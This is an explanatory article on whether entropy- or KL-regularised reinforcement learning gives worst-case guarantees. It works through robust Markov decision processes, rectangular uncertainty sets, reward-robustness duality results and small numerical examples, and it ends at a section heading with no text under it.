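# Does regularised reinforcement learning guarantee worst-case performance when the environment changes?

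## What is a worst-case guarantee for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, in a simulator or in the world, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Regularised reinforcement learning adds to the training objective a term that depends on the policy's probabilities. Two common terms are an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their choices over several actions, and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

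A policy that earns high rewards in training can do badly once the environment changes. For example, a robot that learned to walk in simulation may fall on a more slippery floor, and a stocking rule fitted to last year's demand may order the wrong amounts this year. Operations researchers use the robust Markov decision process to define protection against such changes precisely, and several theorems connect regularisation to it.

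### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P$, which gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, however the process got there. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ is

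$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The rewards and the kernel that the designer assumes in training make up the nominal model.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. Action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state with probability $1-p$. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the other states give 0. The good and bad states both return to the start whatever the action, so the only decision that matters is the one at the start. If $x$ is the probability of choosing action 1 there, the probability of reaching the good state is $xp+(1-x)(1-p)$.

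The value function $v(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. In the example $v(\text{good})=1+\gamma v(\text{start})$ and $v(\text{bad})=\gamma v(\text{start})$. Substituting both into the equation for the start state gives

$$v(\text{start})=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction in front is about 4.74, the return of a process that visits the good state every time. If $p=0.8$, a policy that always takes action 1 earns 80 per cent of that, about 3.79.

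For a general problem, the value function of the best policy solves the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side defines an update that turns one guess at $v$ into another. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the updated guesses differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the update uses the guess only after averaging it and multiplying by $\gamma$. This makes the update a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to it. The equation also shows why an ordinary Markov decision process never requires a random policy. A weighted average over actions cannot exceed its largest term, so in each state some single action does at least as well as any random choice.

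The return can also be written as $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where the occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action. For a fixed kernel, this is linear in the rewards. But the occupancy measure itself depends on the kernel, whose entries multiply one another over successive steps, so a change in transitions is a quite different mathematical problem from a change in rewards.

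### The entropy and KL objectives

The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is $H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. It is 0 when the policy always takes the same action there, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally likely. The entropy-regularised objective adds it to the reward at every step, with a weight $\tau$ that goes by the name of temperature:

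$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(r(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Bigr)\right].$$

The KL-regularised objective instead subtracts $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$ at each step. This penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and positive otherwise. With a uniform reference policy, the KL divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so entropy regularisation is a special case of KL regularisation, as *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) points out.

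*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the usual reason for adding either term, exploration. A policy that keeps trying different actions learns more about them. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, give a second reason, stability during training. Neither reason concerns a changed environment.

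Both objectives have an exact solution. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted regularised value of what follows. The best policy is then the softmax policy

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|s)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\tau},$$

and the regularised value of the state is $\tau\log Z(s)$. For the entropy bonus the same formulas hold without the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web agents, has a proof that takes one line. Fix a state and let $\pi$ be any policy. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

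$$\tau\log Z-\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr]=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The term in brackets is the regularised score of $\pi$ in that state. The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. So no policy scores above $\tau\log Z$, and only the softmax policy reaches that score.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials behaves like a softened maximum. In the entropy case, it lies between the largest $Q$ and the largest $Q$ plus the temperature $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions (*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, 2026). As the temperature falls to zero, the softened maximum becomes the ordinary maximum, which recovers the ordinary Bellman equation (*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized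 and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, the softened update is still a contraction and the optimal policy is unique.

In the three-state example with $p=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.9$, action 1 beats action 2 by $0.9\times(0.8-0.2)=0.54$. The entropy-regularised policy takes action 1 about 99.5 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1, and about 63 per cent of the time at temperature 1. With a KL penalty at temperature 1 and a reference policy that takes action 1 only 20 per cent of the time, the regularised policy takes action 1 30 per cent of the time. These probabilities depend on the temperature, the reference policy and the nominal value of $p$, but not on any other value that $p$ might take.

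### Robust value and rectangular sets

To speak of protection, one has to say against what. An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the collection of models against which the policy should be safe. It may contain different rewards, different kernels or both; the rest of this section varies only the kernel. The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets over the set, and the robust problem is to make that number as large as possible:

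$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The literature often describes the minimum as the choice of an adversary, or "Nature", who sees the policy and then picks the worst kernel in the set. The minimum is useful even without an adversary, because the policy achieves at least that return under every kernel in the set, whatever caused the change.

One natural way to build the set is to estimate a kernel from recorded transitions and include every kernel whose entries lie within some distance of the estimate. The adversary's freedom to combine deviations in different parts of the kernel matters a great deal, and the two standard rules for this are called rectangularity conditions.

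A set of models is sa-rectangular if it is a product of sets, one for each state-action pair, so the adversary can choose the worst transitions for each pair separately. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only. The adversary still chooses the transitions out of each state independently of other states, but the set may link the transitions of different actions in the same state. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse is false. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets that give each state a total budget of deviation for all its actions together. Such a set is s-rectangular because each state has its own budget, but it is not sa-rectangular because using the whole budget on action 1 leaves none for action 2.

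A set of kernels is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in the set, using the first kernel's transitions in some states and the second's in the rest always produces a kernel that is also in the set.

The idea of a robust Markov decision process goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973. The sa-rectangular model in its present form comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named the s-rectangular model in 2013 and worked out much of its theory.

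### Why rectangularity makes the problem solvable

The attraction of the ordinary Bellman equation is that it breaks an infinite sequence of decisions into one-step problems. For the worst case, the corresponding tool is the robust Bellman operator, the one-step update that takes the worst model in the set at each state. For a fixed policy it is

$$(T^\pi v)(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

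The operator is still a contraction with the minimum included, so for any closed uncertainty set, repeated updates again converge to a single solution $v^\pi$. But $v^\pi$ may not be the policy's robust value, because the operator takes a separate minimum in each state, and the worst kernel may differ between states.

Even without rectangularity, $v^\pi$ is at or below the policy's value under every kernel $P$ in the set, which is half of the answer. One ordinary update of $v^\pi$ under $P$ gives at least $v^\pi$ in every state, because $v^\pi$ is already computed for the worst case. Further updates never lower the result, and they converge to the policy's true value under $P$.

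An s-rectangular set ensures that the lower bound $v^\pi$ is the true worst case. The expression inside the minimum for state $s$ involves only the transitions out of $s$, so we can join the worst transitions for every state into one kernel. If the set is s-rectangular, this kernel belongs to the set, and the policy's value under it is exactly $v^\pi$. The same kernel therefore attains the worst case from every starting state. In a coupled set, where the transitions in one state restrict those possible in another, the joined kernel may lie outside the set. The solution $v^\pi$ may then be lower than the policy's value under any kernel in the set. Finding the exact worst case for coupled sets is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known.

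Finding the best policy takes one more step. The operator now maximises over the action probabilities in each state before the minimum applies:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

Policies are rectangular, since the action probabilities in one state don't limit those in another, so the best choices for each state can always be combined into one policy. Grand-Clément proves that for closed, convex, s-rectangular sets the solution of $v=Tv$ is the optimal robust value. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Under the same conditions, some stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, does as well as any policy that also uses the past.

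### Why the best policy may have to be random

Return to the three-state example and suppose that nothing is known about $p$: it may be anything from 0 to 1. Only the start state is uncertain, and one number governs both actions there, so the set is s-rectangular. The robust Bellman equation at the start becomes

$$v(\text{start})=0.9\,\min_{0\le p\le 1}\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr]+0.81\,v(\text{start}).$$

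The bracket is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It equals $x$ at $p=1$ and $1-x$ at $p=0$, so the robust value is about $4.74\times\min(x,1-x)$. A policy that always takes action 1 has a robust value of 0 because $p$ might be 0, and one that always takes action 2 has the same value because $p$ might be 1. The best stationary policy takes each action with probability $1/2$ and guarantees about 2.37.

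No cleverer policy does better. If $p=1/2$, both actions lead to the good state half the time, and every policy whatever earns exactly 2.37.

The adversary can now choose the probability of reaching the good state separately for each action, with $p_1$ for action 1 and $p_2$ for action 2, each anywhere from 0 to 1. This set of kernels is sa-rectangular. It contains a kernel with $p_1=p_2=0$, under which the process never visits the good state, so every policy's guarantee is 0. The table compares these numbers with the return under a nominal model with $p=0.8$.

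| Probability of action 1 | Return if $p=0.8$ | Robust value, one $p$ for both actions | Robust value, separate $p_1$ and $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.08 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-tosser gets about 1.42 less return if the nominal model is right, but its return does not depend on $p$.

Whether it helps to choose between actions by flipping a coin depends on the order of averaging and minimising. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst transitions for each action separately. Each action then has a fixed worst-case score, and the policy's score is a weighted average of these, so always choosing the action with the highest score is optimal, as in the ordinary problem. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary must choose one set of transitions that is bad for the whole mixture. Transitions that are bad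 for action 1 may be good for action 2, so a mixture can have a better worst case than either action alone. Ho and colleagues note that in some s-rectangular problems every optimal policy is random.

Randomising does not always improve the guarantee. If $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, action 1 is better for every $p$ in that range, and always taking it guarantees 2.84, compared with 2.37 for choosing by coin toss. When randomising does help, the best probabilities need not be equal. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, the optimal probability of the first action is $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73. This value depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the uncertainty set.

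The guarantee also depends on what the adversary sees before choosing the transitions. Suppose the kernel can change at every step. If the adversary sees the state but not the action, Grand-Clément shows that the worst case for a stationary policy is no worse than with an unchanging kernel from the same s-rectangular set, so the coin-tossing policy still guarantees 2.37. If the adversary also sees the action, it knows the result of the coin toss. The relevant set is then the sa-rectangular one, and the policy's guarantee falls to 0.

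The guarantee also depends on whether the set of possible values of $p$ is convex. If $p$ is either 0 or 1 and never changes, a policy with a memory can toss the coin once, work out $p$ from the state that follows, and reach the good state on every later round. Its guarantee is about 4.29. Allowing values between 0 and 1 removes this advantage, and so does allowing $p$ to switch between 0 and 1 from one visit to the next.

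### What a provable guarantee needs

A claim that a policy is robust is neither true nor false until the uncertainty set is specified. The same coin-tossing policy has a robust value of 2.37 over one set and 0 over another, though the sets differ only in whether one number or two govern the start state. The specification has to say whether rewards, transitions or both may change, by how much, how the changes are linked across actions and states, and whether they may respond to the policy's actions.

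Once the set is given, a worst-case guarantee requires a proven lower bound on the return over all of it. Tests cannot provide one, because the robust value is a minimum over the whole set, and the worst return in a hundred altered simulators only estimates that minimum from above. A proof can still be short. Derman and colleagues describe the robust value function as the largest function $v$ that satisfies $v\le T^\pi_P v$ for every model in the set, where $T^\pi_P$ is the ordinary one-step update for policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$. Any function that satisfies this inequality is therefore a valid lower bound. For the coin-tosser, try 2.3 at the start, which gives $1+0.9\times2.3=3.07$ in the good state and 2.07 in the bad one. The update at the start is $0.9\times(3.07+2.07)/2\approx2.31$, whatever $p$ is. Since 2.31 exceeds 2.3, the policy earns at least 2.3 under every kernel in the set.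 This check is short because there are only three states, and doing it for a trained neural network is a research problem. A checkable number that is proved to be at or below the robust value is called a certificate.

The designer still needs a reason to think that the environment in which the policy will run lies inside the set. Mathematics can supply one only under assumptions. If a set built from data contains the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the policy earns its computed robust value or more. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise; it follows because the robust value is the minimum over all kernels in the set. But the argument assumes that the policy will face the same kernel that produced the data. If the environment changes after the data collection, the 95 per cent applies to the old environment, and the designer must justify the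 set from knowledge of what can change and how far. A designer who lacks that knowledge can enlarge the set for safety, but this lowers the bound. In the example, allowing the two actions to fail together reduces it from 2.37 to zero.

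## What does entropy or KL regularisation of the policy protect against?

An entropy or KL term in the training objective protects a policy against changes in the rewards. For every policy, the KL-regularised return equals the lowest ordinary return over a particular set of altered rewards, as long as the transition kernel stays nominal. Several groups published versions of this result in 2021 and 2022, which differ in their reward sets and in the conclusions a designer can draw from them.

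### From a penalty to an adversary

Take a single state first, and let an adversary lower the reward of each action $a$ by an amount $\Delta(a)$. A negative $\Delta(a)$ raises the reward. The link between the penalty and the adversary comes from convex duality, which rewrites a convex function as the maximum of a family of straight-line functions. A convex penalty $\Omega(\pi)$ has a conjugate, $\Omega^*(\Delta)=\max_\pi\bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\Omega(\pi)\bigr]$, and taking the conjugate a second time gives back the penalty:

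$$\Omega(\pi)=\max_\Delta\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\Omega^*(\Delta)\Bigr].$$

Subtracting both sides from the expected reward gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\Omega(\pi)=\min_\Delta\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)\bigl(r(a)-\Delta(a)\bigr)+\Omega^*(\Delta)\Bigr].$$

The left-hand side is the regularised objective. On the right, the policy receives the altered rewards, and the adversary incurs a penalty $\Omega^*(\Delta)$ for altering them.

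Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved the general result for Markov decision processes in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021). It holds for any convex penalty, including penalties on how often the policy visits each state, whereas earlier work had made the connection only for entropy. They also showed that the best total is the same whether the adversary picks the rewards before or after the policy is chosen.

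Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the KL case in detail. They extend the KL divergence to non-negative weights that need not sum to 1, and the price for a penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ becomes

$$\Omega^*(\Delta)=\tau\Bigl(\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}-1\Bigr).$$

To find the worst case for a given policy, set the derivative with respect to $\Delta(a)$ to zero. This gives $\pi(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$, or

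$$\Delta_\pi(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Brekelmans and colleagues write $1/\beta$ for the temperature $\tau$. The adversary lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often. The penalty for this change is $\tau(\sum_a\pi(a)-1)=0$. Because the worst-case change has zero penalty, the penalty can be replaced by a hard constraint that lets the adversary choose any reward reduction $\Delta$ with $\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$.

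There is also a direct proof. For any $\Delta$,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)}\le\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau},$$

because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Under the hard limit the right-hand side is at most zero. So the adversary can take at most $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the expected reward, and $\Delta_\pi$ takes exactly that much.

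With many states, impose the limit in each one. Let $\mathcal{R}$ contain every reward function $r-\Delta$ for which $\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)e^{\Delta(s,a)/\tau}\le1$ in every state $s$. Multiply each state's inequality by the discounted number of visits to that state, and add up. The visits depend on the policy and the kernel but not on the rewards, so for every policy

$$\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r'(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

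The right-hand side is the KL-regularised return, so a policy that maximises it also maximises the robust value over $\mathcal{R}$. The equation also holds for policies that are not optimal. Even for a half-trained policy, the KL-regularised return, if computed exactly, is a valid lower bound on the policy's value across the whole set.

### A bandit with rewards 2 and 1

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses a two-armed bandit, which is a problem with one state, two actions and one step. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1. With a uniform reference policy and a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives arm 1 a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e)\approx0.731$ and arm 2 a probability of 0.269.

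For this policy, the worst change lowers the reward of arm 1 by $\log(0.731/0.5)\approx0.38$ and raises that of arm 2 by 0.62. Both arms then give a reward of 1.62, which equals the KL-regularised value (the original expected reward of 1.73 minus a KL penalty of 0.11). No policy can guarantee more, because every policy has an expected reward of 1.62 under this change.

| Policy | Probability of arm 1 | Return if the rewards are 2 and 1 | Guaranteed return over the set |
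|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| KL-regularised | 0.731 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The greedy policy always takes arm 1, and its guarantee is $2-\log2\approx1.31$. The adversary can approach this value but not reach it. To lower arm 1's reward to 1.32, it must raise arm 2's to about 4.65, and lowering arm 1's further requires raising arm 2's even more. A greedy policy handles such rewards badly because it never tries arm 2, which has become valuable.

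The equal rewards of 1.62 are an example of what game theorists call an indifference condition. At equilibrium, a player who mixes several actions gains nothing by switching between them. Ortega and Lee described this condition for single decisions in 2014, and Brekelmans and colleagues extended it to many steps. For the optimal KL-regularised policy, $Q(s,a)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}$ equals the value of the state for every action. Checking this equality numerically tests whether training has reached the optimum.

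That test used a small grid world in which the agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. In the cell beside the pill, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised the reward for moving up or down towards the water. The policy trained at high temperature withstood large changes of this kind but had a lower regularised return, while the one trained at low temperature was almost deterministic and withstood only small changes.

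### Which reward changes the guarantee covers

The set $\mathcal{R}$ is easy to misread as "all rewards close to the training rewards". Since $e^x\ge1+x$, every permitted change satisfies

$$\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,\Delta(s,a)\le0.$$

The expected reward of the reference policy therefore never falls in any state, so the adversary can make some actions worse only by making others better. In the bandit, the average of the two rewards never drops below 1.5.

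This limit excludes some ordinary errors. Suppose that arm 1's true reward is 1.5, lower than expected, and arm 2's is still 1. The limit requires $\tfrac12(e^{0.5}+1)$ to be at most 1, but it is 1.32, so these rewards lie outside the set. Raising the temperature never brings them into the set, because one reward has fallen and none has risen. The inequality in the direct proof still gives a weaker bound, which is the guarantee of 1.62 minus $\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$, here 0.28. This bound is 1.34, and the policy's actual expected reward is 1.37.

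At a higher temperature, the guarantee allows one action's reward to fall further, provided another's rises enough to compensate. As the temperature falls to zero, the set of reward functions the guarantee covers shrinks until it contains only rewards at or above the training rewards. As the temperature rises, the set grows towards including every reward function that leaves the reference policy no worse off than in training. At temperature 0.1, the regularised policy takes arm 1 more than 99.99 per cent of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.93. At temperature 10, it takes arm 1 about 52 per cent of the time and guarantees 1.51, while the greedy policy guarantees −4.93 over the same set. The regularised policy's guarantee is higher at temperature 0.1, but it covers far fewer reward functions.

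### From a chosen set of rewards to its regulariser

A designer can also start from the reward errors that seem plausible and work out the penalty. Theorem 1 of Derman and colleagues gives the rule. Derman, Geist and Mannor first published it in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021). Let the true rewards in state $s$ be the nominal rewards $r_0(s,\cdot)$ plus some deviation $\rho$ from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$, with a separate set for each state. The worst expected reward in the state is

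$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{R}_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\bigl(r_0(s,a)+\rho(a)\bigr)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)r_0(s,a)-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities and $\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(y)=\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{R}_s}\sum_a\rho(a)y(a)$ is the support function of the set. The theorem states that the robust value function of a policy is the largest function $v$ that satisfies, in every state,

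$$v(s)\le(T^\pi v)(s)-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s),$$

with $T^\pi$ the ordinary one-step update under the nominal model. The proof takes the condition $v\le T^\pi v$, which must hold for every reward function in the set, and replaces it with the same condition for the worst reward function. The support function thus acts as a policy regulariser, and the kernel plays no part in it.

The shape of the set of possible rewards determines the regulariser. If each reward may be wrong by up to $\alpha$, independently of the others, the worst case lowers every reward by $\alpha$. The support function is then the constant $\alpha$, so the greedy policy is still optimal.

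If the squared errors in a state sum to at most $\alpha^2$, the regulariser is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared action probabilities. In the bandit, the greedy policy remains optimal for any $\alpha$ up to 1. At $\alpha=2$, the best policy takes arm 1 about 69 per cent of the time and guarantees 0.18, while the greedy policy guarantees 0.

For these budgets, Derman and colleagues also derive a formula for the gradient of the robust value with respect to the policy. The formula uses only the state visits under the nominal kernel, so a designer can train against reward errors in a single unaltered simulator.

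They then work backwards from three familiar regularisers to find an interval of permitted reward changes for each action. Each interval has a lower limit but no upper limit. The table shows the lower limits at temperature 1, with their values for the bandit policy (0.731, 0.269). The Tsallis entropy in the last row is $\tfrac12\bigl(1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2\bigr)$, another measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices.

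| Regulariser | Lowest permitted change to the reward of action $a$ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | $-\log\pi(a)$ | +0.31 | +1.31 |
| KL from a reference | $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)-\log\pi(a)$ | −0.38 | +0.62 |
| Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12(1-\pi(a))$ | +0.13 | +0.37 |

If we multiply each change by the action's probability and sum over the actions, we get the entropy, the negative KL divergence and the Tsallis entropy, respectively. The KL row matches the worst case given by Brekelmans and colleagues.

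A KL-regularised policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy takes, whereas a Tsallis-type penalty can produce a policy that gives some of those actions zero probability. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example of the latter with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference and a temperature of 0.1. The regularised policy always takes the first action, yet the worst case still lowers that action's reward to 1.05. The other action's reward is then 0.95, so the two are unequal and the indifference condition fails.

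### Does the set contain the training reward?

Eysenbach and Levine state that the guarantee from entropy-regularised training does not cover the rewards on which the policy trained, though one would expect it to cover at least those. Brekelmans and colleagues disagree that it excludes them.

Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.1 equates the entropy-regularised return with a worst case over altered rewards. In a single state at temperature $\tau$, their limit on the adversary is

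$$\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1,$$

with no reference policy in it. Leaving the rewards alone means $\Delta(a)=0$ for every action, and the sum is then the number of actions, which exceeds 1. So the training reward lies outside the set. In fact the adversary has to raise every reward. In the bandit, the worst case for the entropy-regularised policy pays 2.31 on both arms, which equals the entropy-regularised value. The policy earns only 1.73 on its own training rewards.

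Their set also shrinks as the temperature rises. Eysenbach and Levine call this somewhat surprising, since it suggests that more regularisation gives less robustness.

Measuring KL from a normalised reference policy, one whose probabilities sum to 1, removes both oddities. With a uniform reference over $|A|$ actions, the KL and entropy objectives differ only by the constant $\tau\log|A|$ per step, so they have the same optimal policy. The constant does change the guaranteed value, which in the bandit falls by $\log2$, from 2.31 to 1.62. The limit becomes $\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$. Unchanged rewards satisfy this with equality, so the set includes the training reward, on its boundary. A higher temperature enlarges the set.

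Both calculations are correct for their own sets, but only the KL version gives a bound that applies to the training environment. Treating an entropy-regularised return as a guaranteed return overstates the guarantee by $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 69 with two actions, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

Derman and colleagues' intervals lead to a similar difficulty, even for KL. In the bandit, they require arm 2's reward to be at least 1.62, but its training reward is 1. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger and includes the training reward. Derman and colleagues warn that this larger set may give more conservative policies when the solver is only approximate.

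### Reward sets that change with the policy

In the usual robust problem, the designer fixes an uncertainty set and then compares policies over it. Some of these theorems instead define a separate set for each policy. The intervals of Derman and colleagues depend on $\pi(a)$, so they change whenever training changes the policy, and the designer can't write them down before training ends.

Eysenbach and Levine's set depends on the policy through its state visits. Their adversary must satisfy, at temperature 1,

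$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Bigr]\le\epsilon,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the altered reward and the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits. Suppose a policy reaches some state in one episode out of a thousand. The adversary can cut the rewards there severely and balance the average with small increases elsewhere. For a policy that reaches the state in every episode, the same altered reward function may lie far outside the set. The theorem still gives each policy a valid lower bound, but the bounds of two policies refer to different collections of reward functions.

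The theorem also mistakenly states that the equality holds for some positive $\epsilon$. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the adversary can reduce the return by exactly $\epsilon$ more, so the equality holds only at $\epsilon=0$.

A policy-dependent set also makes experiments harder to interpret. On four simulated control tasks, Eysenbach and Levine scored each policy on its own worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$, and only entropy-regularised training did well. The expected value of that reward is the expected return plus the policy's entropy, which is what entropy-regularised training maximises, apart from the weight on entropy. The result confirms that the optimisation worked, but it provides little evidence of robustness to errors that arise independently of the policy.

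For penalties on action probabilities, the adversary's set need not depend on the policy. For any convex penalty $\Omega$, the adversary can choose any $\Delta$ that satisfies $\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)\le\Omega(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, and the worst case over this set still equals the penalty. For KL, this set is $\mathcal{R}$, with a separate limit in each state. Eysenbach and Levine also switch to a limit in each state for their worked examples.

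### The temperature is not an estimate of reward error

Even a fixed set may have little to do with the errors that occur. The KL set depends on the temperature and the reference policy, neither of which reflects how well the designer knows the rewards. Two designers who use the same temperature and reference policy get the same set of permitted changes, even if one has tried each arm ten times and the other a million times. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10 and keeps the temperature, the set becomes a tenth as large relative to the rewards, although the designer has learned nothing new about them.

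A designer who has a list of plausible reward functions can adapt the training reward to it. Eysenbach and Levine propose to search for a training reward $r^*$ whose own set contains the whole list, which in a single state means

$$\sum_a e^{r^*(a)-r'(a)}\le1\quad\text{for every }r'\text{ on the list}.$$

The entropy-regularised return under $r^*$ is then a lower bound on the worst return over the list. The set omits $r^*$, but this does no harm here because $r^*$ is only a tool for training. On ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions, the method averaged 0.91, with results scaled so that the best achievable worst case was 1. Choosing arms uniformly at random averaged 0.60, and optimising for the lowest listed reward of each arm averaged 0.56. The method loses some value because the set around $r^*$ also contains reward functions that are not on the list.

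For any list whose best robust policy $\pi^*$ gives every action some probability, entropy-regularised training on the reward $\log\pi^*(a|s)$ at temperature 1 recovers $\pi^*$ exactly. But the designer would have to solve the robust problem first to write that reward down.

All these guarantees also assume the nominal kernel. In the three-state example, the regularised policy at temperature 1 has a return of 2.74 under the nominal model with $p=0.8$. With a uniform reference, its guarantee over the reward set is 2.56. If the rewards stay the same but $p$ falls to 0.2, its return falls to 1.99, below the guarantee.

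## Which regulariser matches s-rectangular uncertainty about transitions?

Every s-rectangular set of transition kernels has an exact regulariser, a penalty that turns the ordinary return into the robust value. This regulariser depends on the value function, whereas entropy and a KL penalty on the policy do not. Sending the process to the wrong next state doesn't change the return if all next states have the same value, but it can lower the return greatly if one of them has a very low value. A penalty computed only from the action probabilities is the same in both cases.

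### From a set of kernels to a penalty

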